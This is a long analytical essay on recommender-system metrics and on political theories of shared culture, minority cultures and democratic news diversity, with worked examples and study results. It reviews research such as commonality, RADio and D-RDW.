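Ferraro and colleagues tested the metric on three public datasets. MovieLens contains about a million ratings from 6,040 people on some 3,900 films. The Last.fm data covers 18,711 people's listening records for 28,341 items of music, and the LibraryThing data contains 7,279 people's ratings of 37,232 books. The researchers took the place of editors and chose the categories, such as work by women, independent productions and various non-Western regions.

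They then ranked a set of recommenders by commonality and by existing metrics, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how often two metrics put a pair of recommenders in the same order. It is 1 if the metrics agree on every pair, −1 if they agree on none, and 0 if they agree on half.

| Correlation with commonality | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (NDCG) | −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
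| Fairness (disparate exposure) | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Fairness (absolute gap in exposure) | 0.34 | 0.61 | −0.65 |
| Diversity within each user's list | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Distance from what the user already likes | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The results for accuracy and fairness vary so much that a service could not substitute any of these metrics for commonality. On books, one fairness metric produces almost the same ranking as commonality, while another produces nearly the reverse.

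The diversity results give less support to the claim that commonality measures something new. A correlation of 0.85 means that the two metrics rank about 93 per cent of pairs of music recommenders in the same order, so a music service would usually have made the same choice with an existing metric. Ferraro and colleagues reply that the older metrics measure average exposure, whereas theirs measures exposure of everyone at once. This difference matters most when a service treats its users very unequally. The recommenders in the test, none of which was built to raise commonality, may not have differed much in this respect.

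An earlier experiment by Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022), reported in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, suggested a sharper conflict with accuracy. It used only the film ratings and found a correlation of −0.45 between commonality and NDCG. The most accurate recommender, a form of matrix factorisation, had very low average commonality. A random ordering of the films was the least accurate but had much higher commonality. This is probably because personalisation pushes some categories to the very bottom of some users' lists, which makes the product across users very small, while a random order gives everyone at least a slight chance of seeing those categories.

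The 2022 experiment averaged commonality across categories. When the categories were combined with the Borda method instead, the correlation between accuracy and commonality on the same film ratings weakened to −0.21, and on music more accurate recommenders had higher commonality. The apparent conflict between accuracy and common experience therefore depends a good deal on the medium and on how one combines the categories.

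Cultural databases lack many category labels, so Ferraro and colleagues also removed more and more labels and checked whether the recommenders' ranking on each metric changed. The ranking by commonality changed little, and less than the rankings by most of the fairness and diversity metrics, because the missing labels lowered every recommender's commonality score in a similar way. Real gaps may be less even, since databases probably describe famous artists from a region better than obscure ones. If so, a service that recommends only the famous ones will appear to cover more of the region's music than it does.

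### Mixing promoted items into personalised lists

A service can raise commonality without building a new recommender. Ferraro and colleagues make a second list from a user's personalised ranking by going through the promoted categories in turn, each time taking the category's highest-ranked item. They then interleave the two lists. Each position in the final list goes to the next personalised item with probability $p$ and to the next promoted item otherwise. If $p$ is 1, the user gets her original recommendations, and if it is 0, she gets the promoted list first.

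On the film data, as the share of promoted items grew, commonality rose and accuracy fell gradually. Recommenders that were more accurate at the start mostly remained so at any given level of commonality. Some of the less accurate ones changed rank, which Ferraro and colleagues interpret as a sign that these systems had been underexposing certain films. They present the procedure as a proof of concept and expect better methods to lose less accuracy.

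The loss is small partly because the procedure still personalises recommendations. Someone who likes thrillers will get a thriller from South Asia and a thriller by a woman, if there are any. This is a sensible way to introduce people to unfamiliar work, although it also keeps them close to what they know.

The more categories editors promote, the less often interleaving exposes listeners to each one. If $p$ is 0.8, one track in five comes from the promoted list. With ten categories, as in the music test, a listener would have to play about fifty tracks to hear one from each, unless some tracks belonged to several categories. Editors who want people to become familiar with a culture, not just come across it once, must either promote fewer categories at a time or give promoted tracks a larger share of the list.

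### Where the metric departs from the goal

Because commonality multiplies users' familiarity scores together, it is extremely sensitive to individual users. If 999 people have a familiarity of 0.9 and one has zero, commonality is zero, the same as for a service that shows the category to nobody. A service that gives all thousand people a familiarity of 0.01 scores higher. Ferraro and colleagues concede that this makes the metric very conservative, but they value its protection against systematic neglect. They have a point, since a service that reached 95 per cent of its users would look successful on most measures even if the other 5 per cent were an entire minority.

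The same strictness creates a problem for anyone who also cares about autonomy. A listener should be able to switch off a diverse default, but if her list then contains nothing from the category, she alone reduces commonality to zero. The designers could exclude people who opt out, but then the service might improve its score by encouraging reluctant users to do so. Setting a minimum value for each person's familiarity would avoid the zero, though someone would have to choose that minimum.

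The metric also treats all users as starting with the same knowledge. In the earlier example, ten of a hundred listeners already love a minority-language song and ninety have never heard it. For Hall's purposes, the service needs to reach the ninety. Commonality requires it to expose the ten as well, even if they already know the song from home or another service. Ferraro and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and left a more realistic model to later work. They add that repeating familiar material can be part of sharing it, but may bore people with niche tastes. A minority listener may be glad to hear music she already knows on a national service.

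A more serious difficulty is that commonality measures familiarity with categories, while Warner's publics form around works. Suppose a category has ten songs, and a service plays five of them to one listener and the other five to her neighbour. Both can have high familiarity with the category, yet they have no song in common to talk about. A random ordering did well in the film experiment even though random lists usually differ between users. Interleaving can also give users different items, since it picks the item from each category that suits each user best. Knowing different songs from the same tradition may be enough for the mutual understanding that Hall wanted, but it is not the shared experience of a cinema audience.

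A place in a list also does not guarantee that anyone listens. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) separately records what news readers say they prefer, what a recommender shows them and what they click, because these can differ. Ferraro and colleagues' browsing model accounts only for how far down a list people look, not for skipping, so it counts a listener who skips every promoted song as gaining as much familiarity as one who plays them all.

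Even when two people hear the same song, a personalised service presents it to each as a choice made for her alone. Born and Diaz concede that their metric does not capture whether listeners are aware of themselves as a public, and they blame interfaces that give no sign that a track is shared. Editors could label a song as one that everybody is receiving that week, or give people a place to discuss it. The label would also make the purpose of the recommendation clearer, which would help to answer the objection to hidden nudges. It might put some listeners off, and the experiments on past ratings cannot show how many.

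Broadcasters have begun to try the metric on their own services. CORDIS's report on the EU-funded project behind this work, *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, describes collaborations with the BBC and Radio Canada and a plan to adapt commonality to news. In a profile of the project, *Examining the influence of AI on music*, Born discusses results from the BBC's historical audience data. The team looked at *Americast*, a programme about American politics, and at the Proms, a classical music festival whose audience is older and better off than average. They examined the effect of pinning, in which editors give an item a fixed place for everyone.

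Pinning solves the problem of different works because everybody gets the same one. Born reports that all six of the BBC's main demographic groups converged on *Americast* when editors pinned it, and that pinning would bring more young people and people from lower socio-economic groups to the Proms. The profile includes no figures for either result. The choice of programmes also makes the trial mainly a test of universality. The Proms are already among the most prestigious events in British music, so bringing a wider audience to them does little to show whether pinning would work for a song in a minority language.

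## The view that recommenders should support distinct identities and minority cultures

Some people would put a minority culture's own audience first and judge a recommender mainly by how minority cultures fare on it. For a song in a minority language, reaching the perhaps few thousand people who would play it every week may matter more than reaching a national audience. A service that finds those people keeps the singer in work and the language in use, even if nobody else in the country hears the song. Ferraro and colleagues include this aim in cultural citizenship, as intracultural exposure, but their metric gives it no priority over reaching everybody else.

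The philosophical case for this view comes largely from work published around 1990. Its main writers disagree about why minority cultures matter, and they would want different things from a recommender.

### Why minority cultures might deserve support

Charles Taylor's essay *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) argues that people work out who they are in conversation with others, so a society that shows them a demeaning picture of themselves can do them real damage, and some come to believe it. Taylor calls recognition "a vital human need", though he allows that people may debate whether its effects have been exaggerated. A music service gives listeners a picture of themselves through the music it offers, how it labels that music and what it leaves out. It can predict a Roma teenager's next click perfectly and still show her a demeaning picture, for example if her search for Roma music returns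 mostly novelty party playlists.

Critics of strict liberal neutrality complain that its supposedly neutral rules reflect the majority's culture. Taylor rejects it because he thinks it cannot accommodate many minorities' desire for their cultures to survive. French-speaking Quebeckers want later generations to include French speakers, so their policies are meant to create new members of the community as well as serve existing ones. By that standard, a service can satisfy all its French-speaking listeners and still fail if their children grow up hearing only English.

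Taylor also argues that we should approach any culture that has sustained a whole society for a long time on the assumption that it has something to offer, but that nobody can demand a favourable verdict as a right. A fair judgement may also require new standards. His example is the raga, a melodic framework in Indian classical music, which a listener will misjudge by the standards of European keyboard music. Many raga performances open slowly, so a recommender that treats a skip in the first thirty seconds as dislike may make the same mistake. Taylor's argument supports giving such music a proper hearing, but not guaranteeing it a top ranking.

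Will Kymlicka, another Canadian philosopher, starts from individual freedom. To choose how to live, people need options that mean something to them. Their culture supplies both the options and the meaning, so Kymlicka calls it a "context of choice". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks members of a minority need their own culture, and not just access to the majority's, because giving up one's culture is very hard and self-respect depends on the respect others give one's group. He argues that minorities are entitled to special protections because they have less access to their own culture than the majority has to its own.

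For a recommender, this suggests comparing how much effort listeners from different cultures need to find music from their own culture. If a majority listener finds hers on the first screen, but a Sámi listener has to know an artist's name and type it in, the Sámi listener has worse access to her culture, even though the catalogue contains its music.

Taylor objects that Kymlicka's argument justifies protecting people who already depend on a culture, but not ensuring that the culture survives indefinitely. The disagreement affects how strongly a recommender should promote a minority culture. If a child is embarrassed by her family's language and skips every song in it, Kymlicka's argument supports keeping the songs easy to find while she makes up her mind. Someone who wants the language to survive would also want the service to try to persuade her to listen to them.

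Iris Marion Young, in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), distinguishes a social group from an aggregate, such as everyone with brown eyes, and from an association that people choose to join, such as a chess club. People usually find themselves already in a social group, partly because others treat them as members, and membership shapes their lives whether or not they identify with the group. A recommender sorts users into aggregates, such as people who play sad guitar music at night. Members of one ethnic minority may be scattered over hundreds of these clusters, and a company that looks only at clusters will not notice if it serves most of these people badly. Young's account gives the company a reason to check its results by social group, though groups overlap and change, so any fixed list of them is open to dispute.

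In *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, the political theorist Nancy Fraser (1990) argued that subordinated groups need their own forums for debate, which she called subaltern counterpublics. Members use them to "formulate oppositional interpretations of their identities, interests, and needs" (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Nancy Fraser*, 2016). *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* credits her article with helping to replace the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's single public sphere with several competing ones. Counterpublics give members a place to regroup and to prepare arguments for a wider audience. A recommender that served both purposes would help members find one another and later show some of their work to outsiders. If a recommender shows a tentative discussion among young Muslim women to millions of strangers on the day it begins, the women may stop talking. If it never shows outsiders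 anything, the group may end up isolated, an objection that applies to this whole view.

### Measuring fairness to listeners and to creators

These arguments support several practical aims. Minority users should get recommendations as good as anyone else's, and minority creators should get a fair share of the audience. People should be able to find work in minority languages, and labels should describe minority cultures accurately.

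The second aim needs a measure of exposure. In the browsing model that Ferraro and colleagues use, a listener with patience $\gamma$ reaches position $k$ in her list with probability $\gamma^{k-1}$. The exposure share of a group of creators $g$ is the share of all this attention that goes to their work:

$$E_g = \frac{\sum_u \sum_k \gamma^{k-1}\, \mathbb{1}[\text{item } k \text{ in } u\text{'s list is by } g]}{\sum_u \sum_k \gamma^{k-1}}$$

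The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The service is fair to these creators if $E_g$ is close to a target $t_g$.

For users, the simplest measure compares the average quality of recommendations in two groups, using a score such as NDCG:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{u \in A} \text{NDCG}(u) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{u \in B} \text{NDCG}(u)$$

Here $A$ is the majority, $B$ is the minority, and equal service means that $\Delta$ is close to zero.

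A service can satisfy either measure and fail the other. For example, 90 majority listeners might love track A, a mainstream hit, while ten minority listeners love track B, by a local singer in their language. The ten would be just as happy with track C, by a star from a neighbouring country where their language is the main one. Each listener gets one track, and the target for local minority musicians is a tenth of the exposure. Quality is the share of listeners in each group who get a track they love.

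| | Exposure share of local minority musicians | Quality for the majority | Quality for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 plays B to ten majority listeners and A to everyone else | 10% | 0.89 | 0 |
| Service 2 plays A to the majority and C to the minority | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Service 3 plays A to the majority and B to the minority | 10% | 1 | 1 |

Service 1 meets the exposure target by playing the song to people who dislike it, while the people who would love it hear the mainstream hit. Service 2 gives everyone a song they love, but the local singer has no audience and may give up. A company that measured only user satisfaction could not tell Service 2 from Service 3.

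The target $t_g$ is a political choice. It could be the group's share of the population, of the catalogue or of what people already play. If a minority makes up 10 per cent of the population but has recorded only 2 per cent of the songs, perhaps because studios ignored it for decades, a target based on the catalogue would preserve the effects of that neglect. A target based on population would give each of the minority's songs about five times the average exposure.

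For minority languages, exposure share does not distinguish between coming across a song by chance and searching for it. *End-user Algorithmic Auditing for Music Discoverability*, by Porcaro, Gómez and Catarci, takes the term "discoverability" from a report by the culture ministries of Quebec and France on French-language content online. Content is discoverable if it is available and people can find it among a lot of other content, especially when they were not looking for it. The Sámi listener's music is available to her but not very discoverable.

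### What happens to local music

Few musicians of any background get much exposure. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which the recommendations from a system developed at the streaming service Deezer had a Gini coefficient of 0.87. This measure of inequality is 0 if every song is recommended equally often and close to 1 if a single song gets all the recommendations. Popularity bias widened the existing gaps between songs.

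Research on cultural bias has mostly compared countries. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens to music from a listener's own country when a recommender keeps learning from the plays its suggestions produce. They started with the listening records of about 12,000 users of the website Last.fm, covering roughly 100,000 tracks. In each round, the recommender offered every simulated user ten unheard tracks, and the user played one, with a slight preference for those near the top. The researchers then added these plays to the records and retrained the recommender. They ran 100 rounds for each of six recommenders.

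| Recommender | Change in share of local music recommended | Change in share of US music recommended | Shift in each user's mix of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks | −47.5% | +15.6% | 0.13 |
| NeuMF, a neural network | −39.7% | +17.0% | 0.10 |
| MultiVAE, a neural network | −21.2% | +7.5% | 0.09 |
| BPR, a form of matrix factorisation | −6.6% | +3.5% | 0.08 |
| LightGCN, which uses a graph of users and tracks | −3.5% | +0.5% | 0.08 |
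| ItemKNN, which finds tracks similar to those already played | +0.4% | +4.8% | 0.12 |

The changes are relative to what users played at the start, when local music averaged 18 per cent of their listening. Under NeuMF, local music fell to about 11 per cent of recommendations. The differences for LightGCN, and for local music under ItemKNN, are small enough to be due to chance.

The last column compares each user's mix of local, American and other music before and after the simulation, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). ItemKNN kept the average share of local music almost constant but changed individual users' mixes more than any other personalised recommender. This can happen if some people get much more local music than they used to play and others get much less. Many listeners would then get a mix that suits them less well, even though local musicians as a whole would lose nothing.

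Users in Finland, Poland, Russia, Japan and Italy generally saw the largest shifts. The share of local music often fell without a matching rise in American music, so Lesota and colleagues suspect that music from other foreign countries replaced much of it. The simulated users played only recommended tracks and never replayed one. Real listeners often search for and replay music, so the effect on an actual service could be much weaker.

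It might even go the other way. Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, repeated an earlier Last.fm study by Lesota's group using Deezer's records for 30,000 people, split equally between France, Germany and Brazil. Their measure of bias is the share of local music in a user's recommendations minus its share in her listening, averaged over all $M$ users:

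$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{u}\left(L_{\text{rec}}(u) - L(u)\right)$$

With Last.fm's data, NeuMF recommended less local music than users played. With Deezer's data and the same settings, both NeuMF and ItemKNN recommended more local music than users played in all three countries. Last.fm attracts enthusiasts who often prefer older English-language rock, and its Brazilian users played 2.5 times less local music than Deezer's did. The direction of the bias could also change when Matrosova and colleagues trained the algorithms on one country at a time or increased the number of tracks recommended.

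The results could also change with how artists' countries were labelled. Among French users' labelled streams, 50 per cent were local when artists were labelled by where they worked, but only 34 per cent when they were labelled by where they came from. In Germany, NeuMF was biased against local music by the first definition and in favour of it by the second. In Brazil, most streams had no country label.

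These studies show that the choice of recommender can greatly affect local music, but they do not establish that recommenders in general suppress it. They also provide little evidence about minorities within a country. A Breton folk singer and a Parisian pop star both count as French, so a service could replace one with the other without changing the results. Testing what happens to Breton music would require reliable labels for language and tradition.

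### How services label music

Such labels are often poor. For *Engineered Inequality*, Campos Valverde (2025) examined streaming services' interfaces and publicity, observed industry conferences and interviewed people in the business to learn how the services classify music. The services advertise their international expertise, but she found their classifications Western-centric, incoherent and full of errors. She argues that these systems help to reproduce ideas about culture and race. This resembles what Young called "cultural imperialism", in which a dominant group treats its own experience as the norm and marks everyone else as different. The label "world music", for example, sets most of humanity's traditions apart from that norm.

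Even very successful artists can lack labels. Matrosova and colleagues mention Jul, a French rapper who was among the most streamed artists on Deezer in France but had no genre label in MusicBrainz, the open database on which much of this research relies. A less famous musician from a group with few volunteers editing the database is even more likely to lack a label.

Bad labels also mislead outsiders. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025) points out that listeners exploring an unfamiliar tradition may come away with a false idea of it if the service misrepresents the music. Extra exposure then spreads the mistake, so accurate labels need to come before any quota.

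Labels meant to improve recommendations carry a similar risk. In *Nearest but Not Dearest* (2026), four professional curators marked unsuitable matches between tracks, using categories such as "wrong language" and "devotional". A hymn, for example, is marked only when it does not fit the track the search started from. But if curators reject Welsh songs after English ones more readily than English songs after Welsh ones, the software will learn to keep Welsh music apart. The paper recommends checking the results separately for each kind of starting track.

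### Whether listeners notice

Lorenzo Porcaro, a researcher at Sapienza University of Rome, has run two interview studies on what listeners notice. They bear on whether users will complain when a company represents their culture badly.

For the first study, *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*, Porcaro and Monaldi (2026) asked 21 Italian adults a single open question about music platforms and how well algorithms reflect musical reality, then let them talk for 17 minutes on average. They divided the transcripts into 107 passages and grouped these by which emotionally significant words occurred together. Of the passages, 48 per cent concerned everyday familiarity with services such as Spotify and TikTok, 22 per cent contrasted Italian music with English or American music, 19 per cent treated algorithms as remote, and 11 per cent dealt with representation, nearly always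 of men and women and in vague terms.

Porcaro and Monaldi conclude that listeners readily notice differences of language and nationality but may miss subtler harms, so services should audit themselves instead of waiting for complaints. The sample is small, and they offer their themes as hypotheses. Italians are also a majority in Italy, where local music dominates, so a German-speaking listener in South Tyrol might have raised different issues.

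In the second study, *Surfacing Problematic Recommender System Behaviors Affecting Music Discoverability*, Porcaro, Mirabella and colleagues (2026) asked 20 young Italians who had grown up with digital media to say what they were thinking while they looked for new music. These listeners raised more pointed concerns. They thought that recommendations reinforced social biases, that commercial interests decided what got exposure, and that the software confined them to narrow niches. Commenting on a service while using it may bring out problems that people do not mention in general conversation. The interviewers may also have prompted some of these concerns, since the project's published plan was to discuss known cases of bias with participants first. Either way, the complaint about niches is a problem for anyone who wants recommenders to support distinct identities, because a service that gave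 minority listeners mainly their own group's music could provoke it too.

### When protecting a culture binds its members

Some members of a minority want to get away from its traditions, and measures that protect the group can give more power to the people those members are trying to escape. Conservative leaders might ask a video service to keep feminist films away from the community's daughters and call this respect for their culture.

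Kymlicka replies by distinguishing internal restrictions from external protections. Internal restrictions limit the freedom of a group's own members in order to preserve its way of life, while external protections shield the group from the decisions of the larger society. He values culture because it makes individual choice possible, so he can support external protections while rejecting most internal restrictions. He adds that minorities ask for internal restrictions much less often than external protections.

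Many of the measures discussed here are external protections. Reserving space for Māori songs on a national playlist, or correcting a label, changes how a majority institution treats Māori culture without stopping Māori listeners from playing something else. Filtering films for users the software has identified as members of a community would be an internal restriction. A default can fall between the two. Farah, the progressive woman whose feed filled with conservative religious content, could scroll past it, but the service had still assigned her to a community based on a guess.

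The distinction is also not always clear. Quebec's language law, which Taylor discusses, protected French against the influence of English partly by preventing French-speaking parents from sending their children to English-language public schools. Critics of Kymlicka argue that some minorities cannot sustain their cultures without limits of this kind. Taylor would permit some such limits. He separates fundamental liberties, such as free speech and freedom of religion, from lesser privileges, such as putting up a shop sign in any language, which a government may restrict for a strong enough reason. Nobody has a fundamental right to have songs listed in a particular order, but being able to find and play a banned or disapproved song is much closer to free speech. So even on Taylor's more permissive view, a service could promote a culture's music but not hide songs by its critics.

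Designers can avoid some of the danger by attaching support to works instead of people. A service can promote songs in a minority language to anyone who seems likely to enjoy them, without deciding who belongs to the minority, and let any listener turn the promotion off. Someone must still choose the songs, and if a community organisation does, it may leave out a gay singer or a woman who mocks the elders. A measure of the group's total exposure would not reveal the omission. Fraser's argument also applies within minorities, since women in a minority may need a forum of their own. A service would therefore have to check how exposure is divided within the group.

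## The view that recommenders should inform citizens and widen debate

Even a minority with its own music and its own forums of the kind Fraser described has to persuade other citizens when parliament votes on its schools. If those citizens know nothing about the schools, they may vote badly, and the minority will bear the consequences. This reason for changing what people see does not depend on their tastes, and it applies mainly to news.

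How far a news recommender should go to inform citizens and widen debate depends on what citizens owe one another. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) derives different answers from different theories of democracy. She develops liberal, participatory and deliberative models of a recommender and briefly sketches a critical one.

A hypothetical example shows how they differ. Parliament is debating whether to close the state schools that teach in a minority language spoken by a tenth of the population. Marta belongs to the minority and reads about local politics and food. Tom belongs to the majority and reads about football.

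### What Marta and Tom would see

On the liberal model, groups and ideas compete for power, and citizens take part mainly by voting. They need to know enough to choose between parties and to hear about a crisis, but otherwise they may read whatever they like. The recommender gives Tom football and Marta local politics, food and, if she wants it, news in her own language. Before an election, it also shows them both where the parties stand on the schools. Nobody may deliberately exclude an opinion, but nobody has to find it an audience either, so the recommender can rank views by popularity. The case for the schools will reach Marta, who looks for it, but probably not Tom. Helberger adds that narrow reading is useful on this model because it produces experts. Marta, for example, may come to know more about school policy than any general reader. The service must still leave readers in control,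 and might let them read anonymously.

In the participatory model, citizens should take an active part in politics, and the common good comes before individual preferences. Tom therefore has to learn about the schools, although he and Marta need not read the same article. He might get a short explainer that begins with a footballer who attended one of them, while she gets an analysis of the bill and news of a public hearing. Helberger is not quite consistent about how much space each view should have. In her discussion she puts equality ahead of proportionality, but in her summary she calls for proportional representation of the main viewpoints. If the share follows population, Marta's community gets about one article in ten.

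Supporters of deliberative democracy think that people form their political preferences through discussion, so everyone should meet good arguments against their own position. They would give the main views equal space, however many people hold them. Personalisation helps because the software can work out which arguments a reader has not yet seen. Tom gets the case for the schools next to the government's case. Marta already knows the case for the schools, so she gets the best argument for closing them, perhaps from a minority parent who wants his children to study in the majority language. Helberger would also include content about different ethnic and linguistic groups, and in their languages. The tone should be calm, and the service should explain its selection so that nobody mistakes it for a complete overview.

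Critical theorists reply that calm, reasoned debate favours people who already have power, because they set the standard of what sounds reasonable. A critical recommender gives prominence to marginalised voices, including angry and provocative ones. Tom might get a furious account by a pupil whose teacher punished her for speaking her own language. Marta would see such accounts too, and they might give her the courage to speak out. She might also see writers whom her own community ignores. The model still treats opponents as adversaries rather than enemies, and it does not permit hate speech.

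The critical model gives a small minority the most protection against other people's indifference, and the liberal model gives the least. But a service that follows the critical model takes sides openly, and Helberger and colleagues accept that such a design may be deliberately biased. Helberger thinks public service media could adopt the deliberative or the critical model but doubts that commercial companies would. She concludes that there is no gold standard. Different models can exist side by side in a country with many news services, but where one service dominates, its choice of model affects almost everyone.

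### Five measures of normative diversity

Most diversity scores measure how much the items in a list differ from one another. A match report and a soup recipe differ a great deal, but Tom learns nothing about the schools from either. *Recommenders with a Mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2021) instead proposed measures of normative diversity, which define diversity according to a stated theory of democracy. These measures apply to whole lists, unlike the public value scores that some broadcasters give to single programmes.

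**Calibration** is the distance, in topic or complexity, between what a reader has read before and what she is offered. A score of 0 means a perfect match.

**Fragmentation** measures how far readers get different news stories. Two articles about the school bill count as the same story, even if they take opposite sides. For each pair of readers, the calculation finds the overlap $A_d$ between the top $d$ stories in their lists, gives more weight to the top with a parameter $s$ between 0 and 1, and subtracts the result from 1:

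$$\text{Fragmentation} = 1 - (1-s)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} s^{d-1} A_d$$

The final score is the average over all pairs.

**Activation** compares the strength of emotion in the recommended articles with that in the pool, the full set of articles the recommender could have chosen. Strong emotion is a rough sign that an article will move people to act, although anger makes some people withdraw.

**Representation** compares the mix of opinions in the list with a target mix. Suppose 80 per cent of the opinions in the pool favour closing the schools and 20 per cent oppose it. For a list of ten opinions, a "reflective" target is 8 in favour and 2 against, an "equal" target is 5 and 5, and an "inverse" target is 2 and 8.

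**Alternative voices** concerns who is speaking. It compares how often the recommender picks up mentions of minority people ($q^+$ of the $p^+$ in the pool) and of majority people ($q^-$ of $p^-$):

$$\text{Alternative voices} = \frac{q^+/p^+}{q^-/p^-}$$

If the pool mentions 20 minority people and 80 majority people, and a list mentions 2 of the minority people and 3 of the majority people, the list covers 10% of the first group and 3.75% of the second, a ratio of about 2.7. A ratio above 1 means the list favours minority people.

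The models differ in the values they require:

| | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration distance, topics | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration distance, complexity | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation target | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | Medium | High |

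The values follow the 2021 paper, including its discussion of fragmentation under the critical model. A later version sets no target for alternative voices under the deliberative model.

Unlike commonality, fragmentation measures whether people have seen the same stories, not just the same category. But it is an average over pairs of readers, so it can be low even when a society is divided. Suppose 90 majority readers all get one set of stories and 10 minority readers all get another, with no overlap. Only 900 of the 4,950 pairs include one reader from each group, so fragmentation is just 0.18. A service in a plural society would need to report the score between groups separately.

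Reflective representation, like an exposure target based on the catalogue, reproduces any past neglect of the minority. The alternative voices metric counts mentions regardless of context, so a report naming a minority suspect counts as much as an interview with a minority teacher.

### RADio and a worked case on minority voices

The original measures use different scales, and only fragmentation accounts for an article's position in the list. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) expresses all five measures as a distance between two distributions, one for the recommended list and one for a context. The context is the reader's history for calibration, other readers' lists for fragmentation, and the pool of available articles for the other three.

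Like the exposure share for minority creators, the list's distribution gives more weight to items near the top. If position $k$ has weight $w_k$, the share of category $x$ in the list is

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{1}[\text{item } k \text{ is in } x]}{\sum_k w_k}$$

RADio then compares this with the context's distribution $P$ using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from their average, $M = (P + Q^*)/2$:

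$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q^*(x)\log_2\frac{Q^*(x)}{M(x)}$$

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For calibration and representation, the 2021 paper used a different divergence, which has no upper limit. Without a correction, it becomes infinite if the list omits a topic or opinion.

Take the same pool, where 20 per cent of the people mentioned belong to a minority, and a list of five articles that each mention one person. For simplicity, let the weights be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

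| Position of minority people | 2021 ratio | Share weighted by rank | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 1 | 9% | 0.02 |
| First | 1 | 44% | 0.05 |
| None in the list | 0 | 0% | 0.11 |
| First and third | 2.7 | 58% | 0.12 |

The old ratio is the same whether a minority voice appears at the top or the bottom of a list, whereas the weighted share reflects its position. But RADio's divergence gives almost the same score to a list with no minority voices and to one that features them heavily, because it measures the size of a difference and not its direction. A critical recommender that maximised the divergence could therefore score well by removing minorities from the news, so anyone using RADio for this purpose should also report the weighted share. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses the framework to assess candidate articles, also notes that its scores are not good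 or bad in themselves.

### Recommenders built to meet these goals

In *D-RDW*, Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first working version of Helberger's deliberative recommender. The software starts with a network linking readers to the articles they have clicked. A random walk goes from a reader to an article she read, then to someone else who read it, and then to another article that person read. After many walks, the articles reached most often are the most likely to interest her. Editors set quotas for the final list, and the software looks for the 20 articles that meet the quotas with the highest total score. If it cannot fill the list, it extends the walks and, if necessary, adds randomly chosen articles.

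Li and colleagues tested the method on click records for 15,339 readers of the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*. Their quotas gave 15 per cent each to articles mentioning only government parties, only opposition parties, both, or independent and foreign parties. The rest mentioned no party. Fewer than 1 per cent of articles in the underlying data mentioned only the opposition, so the quota raised their share about seventeenfold. The researchers compared the method with three neural recommenders, with and without reordering their lists for diversity.

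| | Neural models | Neural models, reordered | D-RDW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation (distance from the pool's mix of parties) | 0.36–0.37 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.56 |
| Fragmentation | 0.61–0.63 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.39 |
| Alternative voices (distance from the pool) | 0.06 | 0.09–0.12 | 0.11 |
| Energy for training, in watt-seconds | 327–523 | 327–523 | 3 |
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.55–0.56 | – | 0.55 |

AUC is the chance that a recommender ranks an article the reader clicked above one she did not, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. None of these systems predicts clicks well. A large distance from the pool's mix of parties is desirable here because that mix is so uneven. Reordering an ordinary recommender's list achieves this about as well as the D-RDW random walk does. The random walk's advantages are instead that readers see more of the same stories as each other and that it uses far less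 energy.

The quotas balance political parties, not cultures. A minority without its own party gains nothing from them, and an article might mention a party just to attack it. Li and colleagues also consider it ideal for recommendations to depart as far as possible from the pool's usual emotional tone, while Vrijenhoek and colleagues want a deliberative recommender to favour calm articles. Both can appeal to Helberger, who lists a diversity of emotions and a rational tone under the same model. Designers who have chosen a theory of democracy therefore still have a good deal to decide.

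Another way to measure viewpoints is by media frames, the angles from which articles present an issue. One article may present migration as a crime issue and another as a cultural identity issue, and this choice can affect how readers see a minority even if neither article states an opinion. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, trained software to assign each article one of 15 frames. They then ranked articles by the reader's predicted interest plus an adjustable bonus for frames unlike those the reader had seen before.

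On Brazilian news, the strongest setting raised the distance between the frames in people's reading history and those in their recommendations from 0.69 to 0.78, but AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.67. A milder setting achieved about 70 per cent of that gain and lowered AUC only to 0.75. Danish readers gained less, partly because they had already seen about 12 of the 15 frames on average, compared with about 4 for Brazilian readers.

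The labels are often wrong, however. The software was trained on American articles and identified the right frame in 67 per cent of American test cases but only 53 per cent of Portuguese-language ones. It was particularly weak on "morality" and "fairness and equality", yet it assigned one of these two frames to half of the Danish articles. Some of the measured diversity may therefore reflect classification errors.

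### What public datasets lack

Improving the labels would require better data. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) examined 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested news recommenders. Microsoft's MIND dataset, which records six weeks of clicks on MSN News in 2019, appeared in 57 per cent of them. Only 30 per cent of the articles in MIND are news, and nearly half of those are American domestic news.

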